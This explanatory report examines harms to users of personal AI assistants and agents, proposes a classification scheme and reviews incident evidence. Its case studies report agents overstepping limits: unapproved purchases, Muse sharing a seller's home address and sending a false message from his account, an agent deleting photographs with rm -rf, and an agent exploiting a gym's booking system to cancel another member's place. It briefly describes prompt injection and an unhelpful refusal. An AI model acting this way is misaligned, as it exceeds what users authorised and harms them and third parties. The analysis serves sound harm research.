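# Harms to users of personal AI assistants, and how tools, memory and autonomy change them

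## What personal assistants do and what counts as harm to their users

A personal assistant is an AI system that serves one person over time in ordinary language, whether it only talks or also acts. People ask these systems about a rash or an awkward letter, and increasingly let them handle email and shopping too. The voice assistants of the 2010s, Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, could do much less. They relied on narrow AI for tasks such as identifying a speaker's command, while their successors run on large general-purpose models. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines these newer assistants as systems that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations.

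That definition leaves out chatbots that only talk, which can still harm users, for example by giving dangerous advice about a medicine. This report therefore counts them as personal assistants too. An agent is a personal assistant that carries out actions in accounts, apps or websites for its user.

### From answering to acting

Each of these products is built on a language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Further training on examples and human ratings turns the predictor into a system that answers questions and follows instructions. Suppose a user types "four days in Lisbon in March, two people, under £900". The model alone can only reply with text, such as suggested neighbourhoods, a rough itinerary and the usual range of fares. Because its training data ends at some past date, it can't give current prices, and a restaurant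 it recommends may have closed. The user makes the bookings and sees every date and price before paying.

A tool is anything outside the model that the assistant can operate, such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment method. The developer gives the model a description of each tool and a format for requests. When the model produces a request in that format, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then uses the result to produce its next request, and this repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. OpenAI brought this arrangement to ChatGPT users in July 2025, with a computer and browser for the model to operate (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). For the Lisbon trip, tools let the assistant search live fares, check the calendar for free days, fill in the hotel's form and, if a card is attached, pay.

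Websites can limit what agents do on them. Delta and United forbid purchases by agents, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). An agent with a browser can also still give outdated advice. Panamericana's *¿Qué se sabe de Muse?* describes a test in which Meta's agent emailed a contact to coordinate a trip to Cape May in New Jersey, then sorted the restaurant tips from the reply into a document and added similar places. The agent also suggested two establishments that had closed years before.

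Memory is information about the user that the assistant stores and brings into later conversations or tasks. Usually, software saves notes or past conversations and inserts the relevant ones into what the model receives next time, without changing the model itself. The Lisbon traveller no longer has to repeat that her partner uses a wheelchair or that she won't take a flight before nine. But the software can also insert notes that are wrong or outdated.

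The last addition is work that continues while the user is away. A schedule or an event starts the model, without anyone sending it a new message. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* reports that actions in ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, can run once, repeat on a schedule, respond to an event or monitor for changes. The assistant can now watch Lisbon fares for three weeks, detect the airline's cancellation notice at night and draft a message to the hotel before the user wakes.

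Autonomy is how much the assistant does between one human check and the next. It doesn't depend on how many tools the assistant has. An assistant with a mailbox, a browser and a payment card has little autonomy if it stops for approval before every click, while one with only a mailbox has a lot if it answers emails all night. Gabriel and colleagues expect more autonomy to lead to more accidents from instructions that the user worded badly or the system misread. For example, a request for a fare "under £900" doesn't say whether the limit includes luggage. The assistant could settle this with a ten-second question, but if it books overnight without asking and guesses wrong, the user may lose the whole fare.

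### The products on sale in autumn 2026

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in Britain in late November. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) lists connections to email, calendar, Instagram and accounts with retailers and travel firms, including Trainline and easyJet. Muse works on a virtual computer in the cloud, continues after the user closes the app, and can pay through Link or Shop Pay, two checkout services that hold the card details. The Week's *Muse* reports that it also asks for access to the user's address book, bank account and credit card to work at full capacity. Muse is free for most users. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods and that it asks before sending an email or buying anything.

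OpenAI launched dots on 29 September, at first for business customers and subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. When a dot has no task, it does background research in the user's connected apps, though The Indian Express reported at the launch that it can only read in that mode. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to the $20 Plus plan worldwide and, across its plans, to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. Dots could use over 4,000 apps and services at launch and can now use more than 10,000 plugins, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. American Plus subscribers can also now let a dot make purchases. Dots draw on the user's past ChatGPT conversations as well. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes an everyday example in which a television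 drops $300 in price a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot notices, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

Claude Duet is still a research preview with a waiting list. Anthropic opened it to paying subscribers in the United States in October and to those in India in late November. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* advertises more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, and Duet starts with the memory a user has built up in the ordinary Claude app. Duet checks connected accounts every few hours instead of continuously, according to El Balad's *أنثروبيك تطلق سلاحها الجديد*. Disconnecting an app stops new access, but whatever Duet has already stored in memory stays there until the user resets the memory, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic make their agents wait for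 the user's agreement before certain actions.

Google introduced its AI agent Gemini Spark in May 2026 and relaunched it on 17 November as Tasks, free of charge in six countries. In the United States, it can telephone businesses and pay with Google Pay up to a limit the user sets, according to ENTER.CO's *Gemini Tasks ya hace diligencias por ti, pero Colombia quedó por fuera*. By early December, Google had opened the free version in 190 countries and territories, but not in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland or Nigeria, as The Geek's *Google сделала ИИ-агента Gemini бесплатным в 190 странах. Но не в России* reports. There it works with Gmail, Calendar, Drive and over 50 outside apps, and can watch flight and hotel prices, among other things.

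Two other products matter less to consumers so far, or less has been published about them. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) announced a beta on 11 August for subscribers to certain plans for Grok and the coding product Cursor. Grok Bot signs in to the user's apps and inboxes from a cloud computer and works around the clock. The company's examples are office jobs such as sales and bug fixes. Perez's *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* briefly mentions Instinct, another personal agent that can make purchases.

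The number of people who use these assistants is far less certain than what the assistants can access. The best figures are for Muse, and they are estimates. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) relays a download count by the market-research firm Sensor Tower for the app's first 40 days, along with a seven-day retention rate of 30%. If that rate held for everyone who installed the app, roughly three million Americans were still using it after the first week. Perez's November figure of "over 10 million users" is so close to the number of downloads that it may count downloads too. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers in early December, but those totals don't show how many people have set up a dot. The "hundreds of millions" in the coverage of Gemini Tasks are people Google offered it to. SpaceXAI gave no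 number for Grok Bot, and Perez gives none for Instinct.

Order counts help put the download figures in context. Dellinger reports in *ChatGPT Is Ready to Reach Into Your Wallet* that Uber counted four rides and 500 food orders from agents in the last week of October, out of roughly 320 million rides and deliveries. Perez nonetheless describes shopping as a top activity in Muse. Both may be true if Muse users mostly buy elsewhere or if some agent orders are mistaken for human ones. The base rate of a harm, meaning how often it occurs among all users or conversations in a given period, depends on the denominator chosen. Twenty botched purchases would be an alarming 4% of 500 orders but a negligible share of ten million downloads.

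### Worse off than what?

A malfunction harms a user only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Before Meta launched its AI agent Muse in Britain, Reuters reported that Meta staff had complained about it, including about a message containing random bank balances. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) adds that most of the reported issues seem to stem from a bug that Meta has since fixed. A user who ignores and deletes such a message is hardly worse off, but one who believes the balance and goes overdrawn has lost money.

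*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm using two such comparisons. A person is harmed if she is worse off overall than she would have been without the AI system or with a more responsibly designed one. The paper is about chatbots with which people form bonds, but the definition doesn't depend on the bond, so it can also be applied to users of personal assistants.

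Users can be "worse off" in many ways. Knox and colleagues' list includes lost money, time and attention, deception, unhappiness and death. It also includes reduced autonomy, by which they mean a person's capacity to set and pursue her own goals. This differs from an assistant's autonomy, which is how long it works between human checks.

The two comparisons can give different results, as in the Lisbon trip. The assistant books non-refundable flights and a hotel for £800 without mentioning that a refundable version cost £820. The user's partner then falls ill, and she cancels the trip. Without the assistant, she would have bought a similar non-refundable package for £900, so on that comparison she is £100 better off and has not been harmed. A better-designed assistant would have shown her the cancellation terms before payment, and she would have chosen the £820 version and got a full refund.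 Compared with that design, the assistant has cost her £800. The definition requires only one adverse comparison, so this counts as user harm.

An assistant can also leave a user worse off than she would have been without it, even when no feasible improvement to its design would have prevented the loss. Suppose an airline's website gives the wrong luggage allowance. Any careful assistant would have relied on the website, but the user on her own would have asked a cousin who flies the route every month. Because she used the assistant instead, she pays £90 at the gate.

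The disagreement between the two comparisons helps people decide how to respond to an incident. If the user is worse off than they would have been with the better design, the developer can repair something, in this case a line of text before the payment button. If the user is worse off only compared with having no assistant, redesign won't help, and the sensible responses are to keep the assistant away from that job or to warn people who use it for that. Both comparisons are needed. Without the better-design test, a product that saves its users a lot of money could do them avoidable damage up to that amount and still count as harmless.

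Both comparisons are weak because they rely on imagined situations. Without the assistant, the user might have searched the web, called a friend or not taken the trip at all, and the record of a single incident is seldom enough to tell which. Knox and colleagues treat harm as a causal claim and offer most of their own causal links as hypotheses to be tested, by randomised trials among other methods. The comparison with a better design has a different problem, because one can always imagine a design that would have prevented the loss. Their method calls for realistic alternatives, which in practice means naming the specific change and counting what users would lose by it. Refusing to book anything, for example, would prevent bad bookings but also deprive users of good ones.

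Knox and colleagues do not count a mere failure to benefit as harm. Yet if the assistant saves the user £100 and a better-designed one would have saved her £150, she is worse off than she would have been with the better one, which literally meets their definition of harm. They exclude failures to benefit because the same failure might also occur in the alternative world, but that reason doesn't cover this case. Their restriction to substantial harm removes most of the small cases. For the rest, a workable reading counts only identifiable losses, such as money gone, an illness made worse or a friendship damaged, and leaves out missed savings.

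Knox and colleagues also sort harms by who bears them: the user, the user's relationships with other people, and society at large. Only harm that falls on the user counts as user harm. If an agent cancels the Lisbon flat by mistake and it stands empty for the week, the owner's loss is harm to a third party, and the forfeited deposit is harm to the user. If thousands of agents send travellers to the same few hotels and prices rise across the city, that is harm to society, even though some of those travellers pay more. Harm to relationships has to be divided case by case. When an agent sends a tactless message to the user's sister, her hurt is not user harm, but if the two then don't speak for months, the user is harmed too.

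## Sorting an incident into a category

Suppose an assistant tells a man he can safely stop taking a medicine, and he ends up in hospital. One person might file the incident under false information and another under physical harm. A third, who learns that the man stopped seeing his doctor months earlier because the assistant was easier to reach, might choose overdependence. All three are correct, but the first category describes what the assistant did, the second how the man was harmed, and the third how he had come to use the assistant.

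Published lists often mix these. Markham, Remfry and colleagues, in *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, set out 13 groups, including false information, dangerous advice, overdependency, and physical or psychological harm, so the man's case would fit at least four. They drew the groups from a narrative review of academic papers and press reports from 2024 and 2025. The list is useful as a reminder of easily forgotten harms, such as effects on critical thinking or on someone's chances at work. But it is a poor basis for counting, because two careful people could put the same case in different groups.

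### Behaviour, loss and circumstances

Sorting only on the assistant's behaviour avoids much of that trouble. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) switched to this approach partway through their study, *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*. Their initial list relied on outcomes such as emotional harm and financial loss. When two researchers applied it to 400 posts, their results diverged, and the list had no category for behaviours such as manipulation. Behaviour is also easier to code, because a transcript usually shows what the assistant wrote but seldom shows what happened to the user afterwards.

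The researchers studied 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users of Replika, a companion app, had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Harassment and violence made up 34% of the harmful cases, and relational transgressions, such as trying to control users or ignoring their feelings, made up 26%. The rest were misinformation (19%), verbal abuse and hate (9%), encouragement of substance abuse or self-harm (7%) and privacy violations (4%). These shares reflect what users chose to screenshot, and they also depend on who coded the excerpts. The researchers found harm in 454 of 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts, or 23%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which coded the rest, must have flagged close to 30% to produce the published total. A gap that size between random samples is unlikely to be due to chance, so the model probably applied the labels more freely than the researchers did.

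Behaviour alone doesn't determine the loss, though. In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people who had lived with mental health problems, and derived separate lists of 19 AI behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 user contexts. They use composite stories built from the answers to show why the lists need to be separate. A harmful suggestion makes "John" distrust the assistant, but the same behaviour physically harms "Leah", who already struggles with her body image. "Jane" and "Raj" both feel they have lost their individuality, Jane because the assistant refused to help her and Raj because it argued him out of his own perceptions. An incident record therefore needs one field for the behaviour and another for the loss.

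The survey included only people who had already had a bad experience with a chatbot, so it can't show how common these harms are. Chandra and colleagues also left physical and financial harms out of their taxonomy, except for bodily harm that followed from psychological effects.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) has a wider scope. It codes 499 publicly reported incidents by the harm (41 kinds), the failure behind it (14 kinds) and who suffered (seven kinds of people or groups), so that causes can be linked to victims. When harm fell on the people using or building a system, the most common failure was hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact. But most of the incidents harmed people who were doing neither, so they are not cases of an assistant harming its own user. The most common failure overall was malicious use,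 often with deepfakes.

In 2024, Gabriel and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, reasoning from the technology and from research on how people use it to risks that might follow. They acknowledge that this leaves blind spots. Risks did not need a reported case to be included. The list covers undue trust, material dependence and manipulation on behalf of developers or third parties, among others.

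All five schemes are poor at classifying actions taken with tools. Gabriel and colleagues discuss accidents from misread instructions, but the nearest heading in their list of risks is assistants "misaligned with user interests", which is broad enough to cover both a deleted mailbox and a flattering reply. Markham and colleagues have no group for actions. Zhang and colleagues mention that an AI system might carry out harmful behaviour as a user's delegate, but report observing no such case. In Chandra and colleagues' survey, 97% of the reported interactions were in text. Li and colleagues coded each system by whether it produced text, images, audio or video, with no value for a system that sends a payment. These gaps are largely because most of the material predates consumer agents.

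Two newer collections cover agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has a field that separates cases where the agent acted from cases where a human acted on its output. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, but 67 involve coding agents and only 17 involve agents that operate a browser. A scheme for classifying harms to users of personal assistants needs to cover bad answers the assistant gives as well as bad purchases it makes.

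### Who started it

Zhang and colleagues also sort each case by the assistant's role, based on whether the user or the assistant started the harmful behaviour and whether the assistant took part directly or only encouraged it.

A *perpetrator* starts the behaviour and carries it out, as when Replika told a user, unprovoked, "You're a failure". An *instigator* introduces the behaviour but leaves the user to carry it out, as when Replika brought up smoking and called it cool. A *facilitator* helps with something the user started. For example, one user wanted to drink heavily, and Replika offered to help. An *enabler* also follows the user's lead, but only approves, makes light of the behaviour or fails to object. The most serious examples are replies that cheered on users who had disclosed suicidal thoughts.

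The category names are best read as describing who started the harmful behaviour and who followed, rather than as assigning guilt, since a program can't be guilty. The order affects what the developer has to fix. If assistants keep starting the behaviour, the developer has to change what they produce unprompted. If users start it, the developer needs a way to detect the danger and respond differently.

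It is harder to tell who started the harm when an agent is involved. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete promotional emails, and it also deletes a letter from the tax office. The user started the task but didn't propose deleting the letter. The roles still apply if they depend on who introduced the harmful step rather than who opened the conversation, which makes the agent the perpetrator.

### A working scheme

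The scheme below sorts on how the assistant contributed to the loss.

| The assistant's contribution | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It acted | The assistant itself carried out the harmful step | An agent cancels the wrong hotel booking |
| It advised | The assistant introduced the claim or plan, and the user followed it | A user takes a dose that the assistant suggested |
| It affirmed a belief | The user brought the belief or plan, and the assistant agreed | The assistant praises a user's decision to give up treatment |
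| It became relied upon | The loss built up through repeated use, and no single reply explains it | A user gradually drops her friends in favour of the assistant |
| It misused personal data | The loss comes from storing, revealing or using information about the user | An agent mentions a diagnosis in an email to the user's employer |
| An outsider steered it | Someone else got the assistant to work against its user | Hidden text on a web page makes an agent forward private mail |

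The last example is a prompt injection, which is text planted in a page, message or file that the assistant mistakes for an instruction from its user. "Advised" also covers advice that the assistant wrongly withheld. Chandra and colleagues list refusal as a harmful behaviour, and one of their participants became more anxious when a chatbot declined to discuss ways of calming down and didn't properly explain why.

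Some entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, show how the categories apply. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, cites several of them. A coding agent reportedly deleted a company's production database, so the harm came from the agent's own action. Meta's AI app reportedly published personal chats without users fully realising it, which belongs under personal data. An outsider allegedly used fraudulent prompts to steer a trading agent into transferring 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet. Another agent reportedly exploited a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waiting list. That harm also came from the agent's action, but it fell on the other member, so the case is not user harm unless the gym punished the user for it.

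Every record should include three more fields. One is the kind of loss. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a safety framework for agents, distinguishes losses of privacy, money, and health or physical safety, among others. These headings suit personal assistants if psychological harm and damaged relationships each get a separate heading. Its "functional and opportunity" heading is too broad here because it includes missed opportunities, which this report leaves out.

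Another is the capability involved, such as plain conversation, memory, a mailbox, a payment method or unattended work. The classifier should record a capability only if the loss depended on it. If a user follows bad medical advice from a chat window, it is irrelevant that her assistant can also shop. The classifier should not rely on the product's advertising to identify the capability, and *The Agent Incident Registry* applies the same rule to coding how autonomous an agent is.

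The record should also show whether anyone can undo the loss, and what that would take. A mistaken order may be refundable for 14 days, but once an employer has read an email, nothing the agent sends afterwards can change that. Developers can use this field to decide where an approval step, at which the assistant must stop until the user agrees to a specific action, would help most.

### When two categories fit

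Many incidents involve more than one contribution, so the scheme needs rules for choosing:

1. List each loss separately, and drop any that fails the two-comparison test of harm.
2. For each loss, choose the contribution without which it would probably not have happened.
3. If several contributions were necessary and one was an outsider's steering, choose that. Otherwise choose the latest, and record the others as secondary.
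4. File the whole incident under the category of its gravest loss.

In this invented incident, Nora tells her assistant that she has cut out almost every kind of food and that her body is "resetting". The assistant praises her discipline for five weeks. She asks twice whether her dizziness means she should stop, and both times it tells her to trust her plan. She then asks what might give her more energy. The assistant, which has permission to spend up to £300, orders £240 of supplements. She faints at work before the parcel arrives, and a hospital treats her for a mineral deficiency. The shop refuses a refund.

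There are two losses, the illness and the £240. The supplements can't have caused the illness, because she hadn't taken any. The assistant's agreement may well have contributed, since she was twice ready to reconsider. Because she brought the diet to the conversation herself, the illness falls under "affirmed a belief" rather than "advised", with the assistant as enabler. The lost money falls under "acted", with the assistant as perpetrator. She had only asked a question, so the purchase was an unauthorised action, meaning one outside what she asked for or agreed to, even though the assistant had technical permission to spend. The illness is more serious, so the incident goes under "affirmed a belief", with "acted" as a secondary category and payment recorded as the capability behind the lost money.

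Suppose the parcel had arrived and a supplement had made her ill, but only because she was already malnourished. If she would have given up the diet without the assistant's encouragement, then both the encouragement and the order were necessary for the illness. The order came last, so the illness would go under "acted".

Classifying an incident by the assistant's latest contribution can hide how common earlier behaviour is. As more assistants get payment tools, more long stretches of harmful agreement will end in a purchase, so the category "affirmed a belief" will seem to shrink even though the behaviour is as common as before. Anyone tracking that behaviour should therefore count secondary categories too. The rule is still useful because the latest contribution was the last point at which a better-designed assistant could have prevented the loss.

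### Grading the evidence

Nora's case is unusually easy to classify because it is invented and all its facts are known. With a real incident, whoever classifies it has to judge separately how well the evidence shows what the assistant did and how well it shows that this caused the loss, because a source can be excellent on one and nearly useless on the other.

A court complaint contains one side's allegations, which no judge has tested at the time of filing. Lawyers may attach long chat records, and the case may later bring out internal documents or expert testimony. The complaint can show a plausible sequence, such as a user's condition worsening after certain replies, but its account of causation is the plaintiff's theory. The entry for Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, on the AI Incident Database's *Vulnerable chatbot users* page therefore uses "allegedly" and "reportedly"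 throughout.

A press account with transcripts is stronger evidence of what the assistant wrote, especially if the reporter read the whole conversation rather than a few screenshots. Reporters can also interview relatives and ask the company for its account. But they usually start from someone who has suffered and work backwards, so they don't see users who received similar replies and came to no harm. They also can't observe what the person would have done without the assistant.

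In a published medical case, a clinician documents symptoms, test results and treatment, which can establish what was physically wrong and sometimes what caused it. If a patient took a substance and blood tests found it at a toxic level, its role in the illness is hard to dispute. But the evidence for the assistant's role may come from the patient's memory of a conversation that the clinician never saw. For psychological harm, the cause of the illness is also harder to establish, because the illness may have come first and led to the long conversations with the assistant.

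An analysis of logs can cover thousands of conversations and show who introduced an idea, how often the assistant agreed and whether the pattern changed over time. Logs don't record what happens after the user closes the app. Zhang and colleagues counted harm as actual only if the user reported it or expressed distress, and treated the rest as potential. Complete logs from a developer would remove the bias that comes from users choosing which screenshots to share, but they still wouldn't show whether someone followed the advice. Without a comparison group, they also can't show what would have happened otherwise.

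A brief source can establish causation in an "acted" case, while a much more detailed one can leave it open in an "affirmed a belief" case. An order record can show that an agent bought the supplements, and a bank statement can show the loss, without any theory of the user's psychology. The remaining dispute is usually about what she asked for.

Coders should record an unknown outcome as unknown. Li and colleagues instead assumed the worst outcome. For example, they coded a chatbot user's decision to have a dog put down, which the chatbot had encouraged, as wrong, although the report didn't show whether it was. This is defensible for a map of possible harms, but it inflates a count of actual ones. *The Agent Incident Registry* is stricter and marks an impact as realised only if a real party experienced it, so a demonstration on a live system doesn't qualify unless it affected someone.

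### What incident databases count

As of March 2026, the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). An incident there is an alleged harm or near-harm, and a widely covered one can have many reports, so neither number shows how many people were harmed.

The AI Incident Database also groups similar cases. If an incident has the same causes, harms and AI system as a known one, the database calls it a "variant" and lists it under the first reported incident instead of giving it a separate entry. If a model gave the same dangerous advice to a thousand people, their cases could all end up under one entry. *Incident 1106* combines several people's cases in its original entry. It covers reports from March to June 2025 of chatbots reinforcing delusions, and lists four named people and several unnamed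 groups as allegedly harmed. The cases include a death, an arrest and several involuntary psychiatric commitments. This entry counts once in the total, as does the entry for Adam Raine. The number of entries is therefore a better guide to how many distinct kinds of failure have been reported than to how often each occurs.

Automatic collection can also lead to double counting. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers and classifies news reports by machine. Its entry *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) labels news of a research study as an incident. The harms in the study may be real, but some of the same people could also appear in other entries. Li and colleagues excluded this monitor from their own study because of its automatic curation and broader definition of an incident.

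Even careful human review can't add cases that nobody reports. The databases Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, which excludes most harm that builds up over months. Sensational and familiar stories get more coverage, while companies have little reason to publicise problems they find themselves. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) notes a lack of incident reporting for commercial chatbots. These gaps affect the counts in *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, where Li and Bickersteth list 108 cases of impersonation or identity theft among the 499 incidents, but only one each of self-harm, addiction and over-reliance. This doesn't show that impersonation is a hundred times as common as over-reliance, because a deepfake of a celebrity quickly makes the news, while someone who slowly stops making her own decisions may never notice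 or report it.

Collections of agent incidents are skewed differently, because many of their cases come from researchers and developers. The largest class in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* is prompt injection against coding agents, with 27 incidents. Yet of the 72 incidents that occurred outside tests and demonstrations, only two were prompt injections of any kind, and 62 involved no attacker. Incidents without an attacker in the catalogue rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. More people used agents in 2026 and more people were looking for failures, so the rise doesn't show that individual agents became more dangerous.

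## Actions the user did not authorise

Suppose a woman returns a swimsuit and asks her assistant for some alternatives from the same shop. An assistant without tools may misread this as a request to choose for her, but it can only write "I'd go for the blue one", and she can correct it. If the assistant can use her account with the shop, the same misreading can lead it to place an order, and she learns of the mistake from the confirmation email.

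In a chat, a mistake can have no effect until the user has read it. Tools remove that safeguard and give the assistant more chances to go wrong. Katherine Bindley reports in the Wall Street Journal, in an article on personal agents carried by Mint, that an agent breaks a request into steps, which it often doesn't spell out for the user. If an errand has 20 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a misreading, the chance of at least one misreading is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A user who checks only the finished result has just one chance to notice a mistake made at any step. The 18% is only an illustration, because real error rates differ from step to step and a later step sometimes corrects an earlier one.

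These harms can occur without an attacker, and even when the agent interprets the request correctly. It may have the facts wrong, use means the user would never have accepted, or fail to stop when it needs her agreement.

### A purchase without approval

Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, uses an agent from the start-up Instinct through the Messages app on her iPhone. According to Mint, she had returned a swimsuit and asked the agent to show her alternatives from the site. It picked one and sent a link asking for her approval. She says she never gave it, but an email then confirmed that she had bought a bikini. She couldn't cancel the order and hoped she could return it.

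Benning says that Instinct sends an approval link for anything involving a credit card, and that this order used store credit. If she is right, approval depended on the payment method, when it should have been required for any purchase, since store credit is also the user's money. But her explanation doesn't account for the link the agent did send. The agent may have placed the order without waiting for her answer, or she may have tapped the link by accident. Instinct's logs could show what happened, but the published account gives only her side.

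The same agent also handled her dinner reservations during a trip to New York. It told her that it had gone ahead and booked a table, although it had information that she had other plans that night. The restaurant's no-show fee was $50 a head. Benning had the agent cancel and ask the restaurant not to charge her, and the restaurant agreed.

An approval step that is triggered only by payments can miss a reservation with a no-show fee, since there may be nothing to pay when the agent books it. The user will still owe the fee if she neither cancels nor turns up, so for approval purposes the reservation is closer to a purchase than to a calendar entry.

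Benning says the agent works perfectly 90% of the time. That is one person's impression, but it illustrates why an assistant needs to be much more reliable once it can act. Someone who gives such an agent ten errands a week should expect about one to go wrong every week, and may not know which until a parcel or a bill arrives.

### A permission wider than the task

*AI Agents' Access to Personal Information Raises Privacy Concerns* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September and let Meta's agent Muse run the sale as an experiment. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted a buyer's offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. Within a day, the buyer was standing outside the house late at night. Muse then sent him the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, though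 Robb knew about neither the visit nor the message.

Robb learned from Meta that Muse had shared the address because of permissions he granted when he first gave it access to his Marketplace profile. Those permissions explain how the agent was able to share it, but they don't settle whether he had agreed to that, since an action can be unauthorised even if the assistant had technical permission.

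Some of what Muse did is defensible. A seller who puts an agent in charge of a listing has arguably agreed to let it accept an offer, and a buyer who collects an item needs to know where to go. It is much harder to argue that Robb had agreed to a stranger coming to his house at night without notice. The last message went further still because it lied about where he was, which no permission to use a Marketplace account covers.

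Robb gave permission before the listing had a buyer, so he couldn't consider who would come or when. Muse needed to ask him later, once it had those details and before it sent the address. Meta says Muse asks before it sends an email or buys anything, but that might not have helped, because Robb was selling and the messages went through Marketplace.

He and the buyer eventually made amends. The main harm was a fright, but the buyer had also learned an address, which could not be undone. The same messages could have done far more damage if the buyer had been less patient or had come to rob an empty house.

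SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* describes another case, in which a tester complained that their Instinct agent sent an email without prior consent. The evidence is thin because the article is a short summary of another outlet's reporting, and it doesn't say what was in the email or whether it did any harm beyond damaging the tester's trust.

### The wrong folder, the wrong child

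Nick Davidov, a developer, asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent that can work on files on a computer, to organise his wife's desktop. Landymore reports in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* that the agent deleted a folder containing 15 years of photographs from her camera. According to a screenshot of the agent's message, a short program it had written for the job ran a deletion command on what the agent took to be a separate, empty folder.

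The command was `rm -rf`, which removes a folder and everything inside it without asking for confirmation. It also bypasses the trash, so Davidov found nothing there. At first he couldn't find the photographs in iCloud, Apple's online storage, either. Apple's support staff told him about a feature that restores an earlier backup, and he recovered the photographs.

The agent interpreted the request reasonably, since removing an empty folder is a sensible part of tidying a desktop, but it wrongly treated this folder as empty. Its choice of command turned that error into a loss. Another standard command, `rmdir`, removes a folder only if it is empty and otherwise returns an error, so using it would have left the photographs in place. That alternative would have had no disadvantage for the user, so this case easily meets the better-design test of harm, even though the backup kept the loss brief.

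The agent's explanation of its own mistake is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model generates such an explanation after the event, in the same way as any other text. It may be a plausible story instead of a record of what led to the command. A log of the commands and a list of the folder's contents would be more reliable. The case is also hard to classify by victim, because Davidov was the user but most of the loss would have fallen on his wife, who had taken the photographs and hadn't asked the agent to do anything.

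Landymore mentions a similar complaint from a programmer, who said that one of Google's agents wiped his hard drive when it was supposed to delete a file cache (a store of temporary copies). In both cases, the user wanted something tidied or deleted, and the agent deleted the wrong thing.

Agents can also confuse people or groups with similar names. Mint reports that Shalini Dinesh let Muse coordinate her son's 13th birthday party. The agent texted the parents a release form for the paintball venue, found restaurants that could handle the guests' allergies and chose the goody bags. But it merged two invited children who had the same first name, so the list showed only one of them coming. It also missed replies like "Oh great, see you there" because it was looking for a clear yes or no. Dinesh checked and corrected the list herself. In another case, a Grok Bot agent confused chat groups with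 similar names and posted its user's bank balances to his colleagues, a privacy harm that a later section discusses.

Dinesh could easily correct the mistake because she knew both children and was looking at a list. If Muse had ordered the food and goody bags based on its own count, she might not have noticed until one child had nothing to eat.

### A rule that nobody had stated

On 10 August, ABC News in Australia reported that a Melbourne man named Andrew had asked his personal AI assistant to book a popular morning gym class. He was running Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, agent software that can give a model access to the internet, email and credit cards. BusinessToday's *AI assistant hacks gym booking system in first known Australian autonomous cyberattack* describes the events.

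The agent examined the programming interface that software uses to send requests to the gym's website. It found a vulnerability and booked classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent sent a request to cancel the first person's place. The gym's system accepted the request because it didn't check whose reservation was being cancelled, and Andrew moved up to third. When he asked the agent to put the other person back, it replied that it couldn't.

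BusinessToday attributes to Andrew a remark that includes the words "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", but the wording reads more like the agent's report to him. If the agent did write it, it checked for a missing safeguard by trying to exploit the gap against a real person. Because the booking system was live, a successful test would also cause a cancellation.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber-security and intelligence agency, responded the next day. ASD (2026) connects the incident with "specification gaming", in which a system finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended. Andrew wanted a higher place on the list. An agent could pursue that by asking the gym, watching for cancellations or removing somebody, and only the last breaks a rule that every gym member takes for granted. He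 had also asked only whether the agent could do it, which a receptionist would have treated as a question rather than an instruction.

TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class was harmless* says that agents cheat because nobody has told them what counts as cheating, which is probably only partly right. If asked, a current language model would very likely say that cancelling a stranger's place is unacceptable, but nothing made the agent consider the question before it sent the request.

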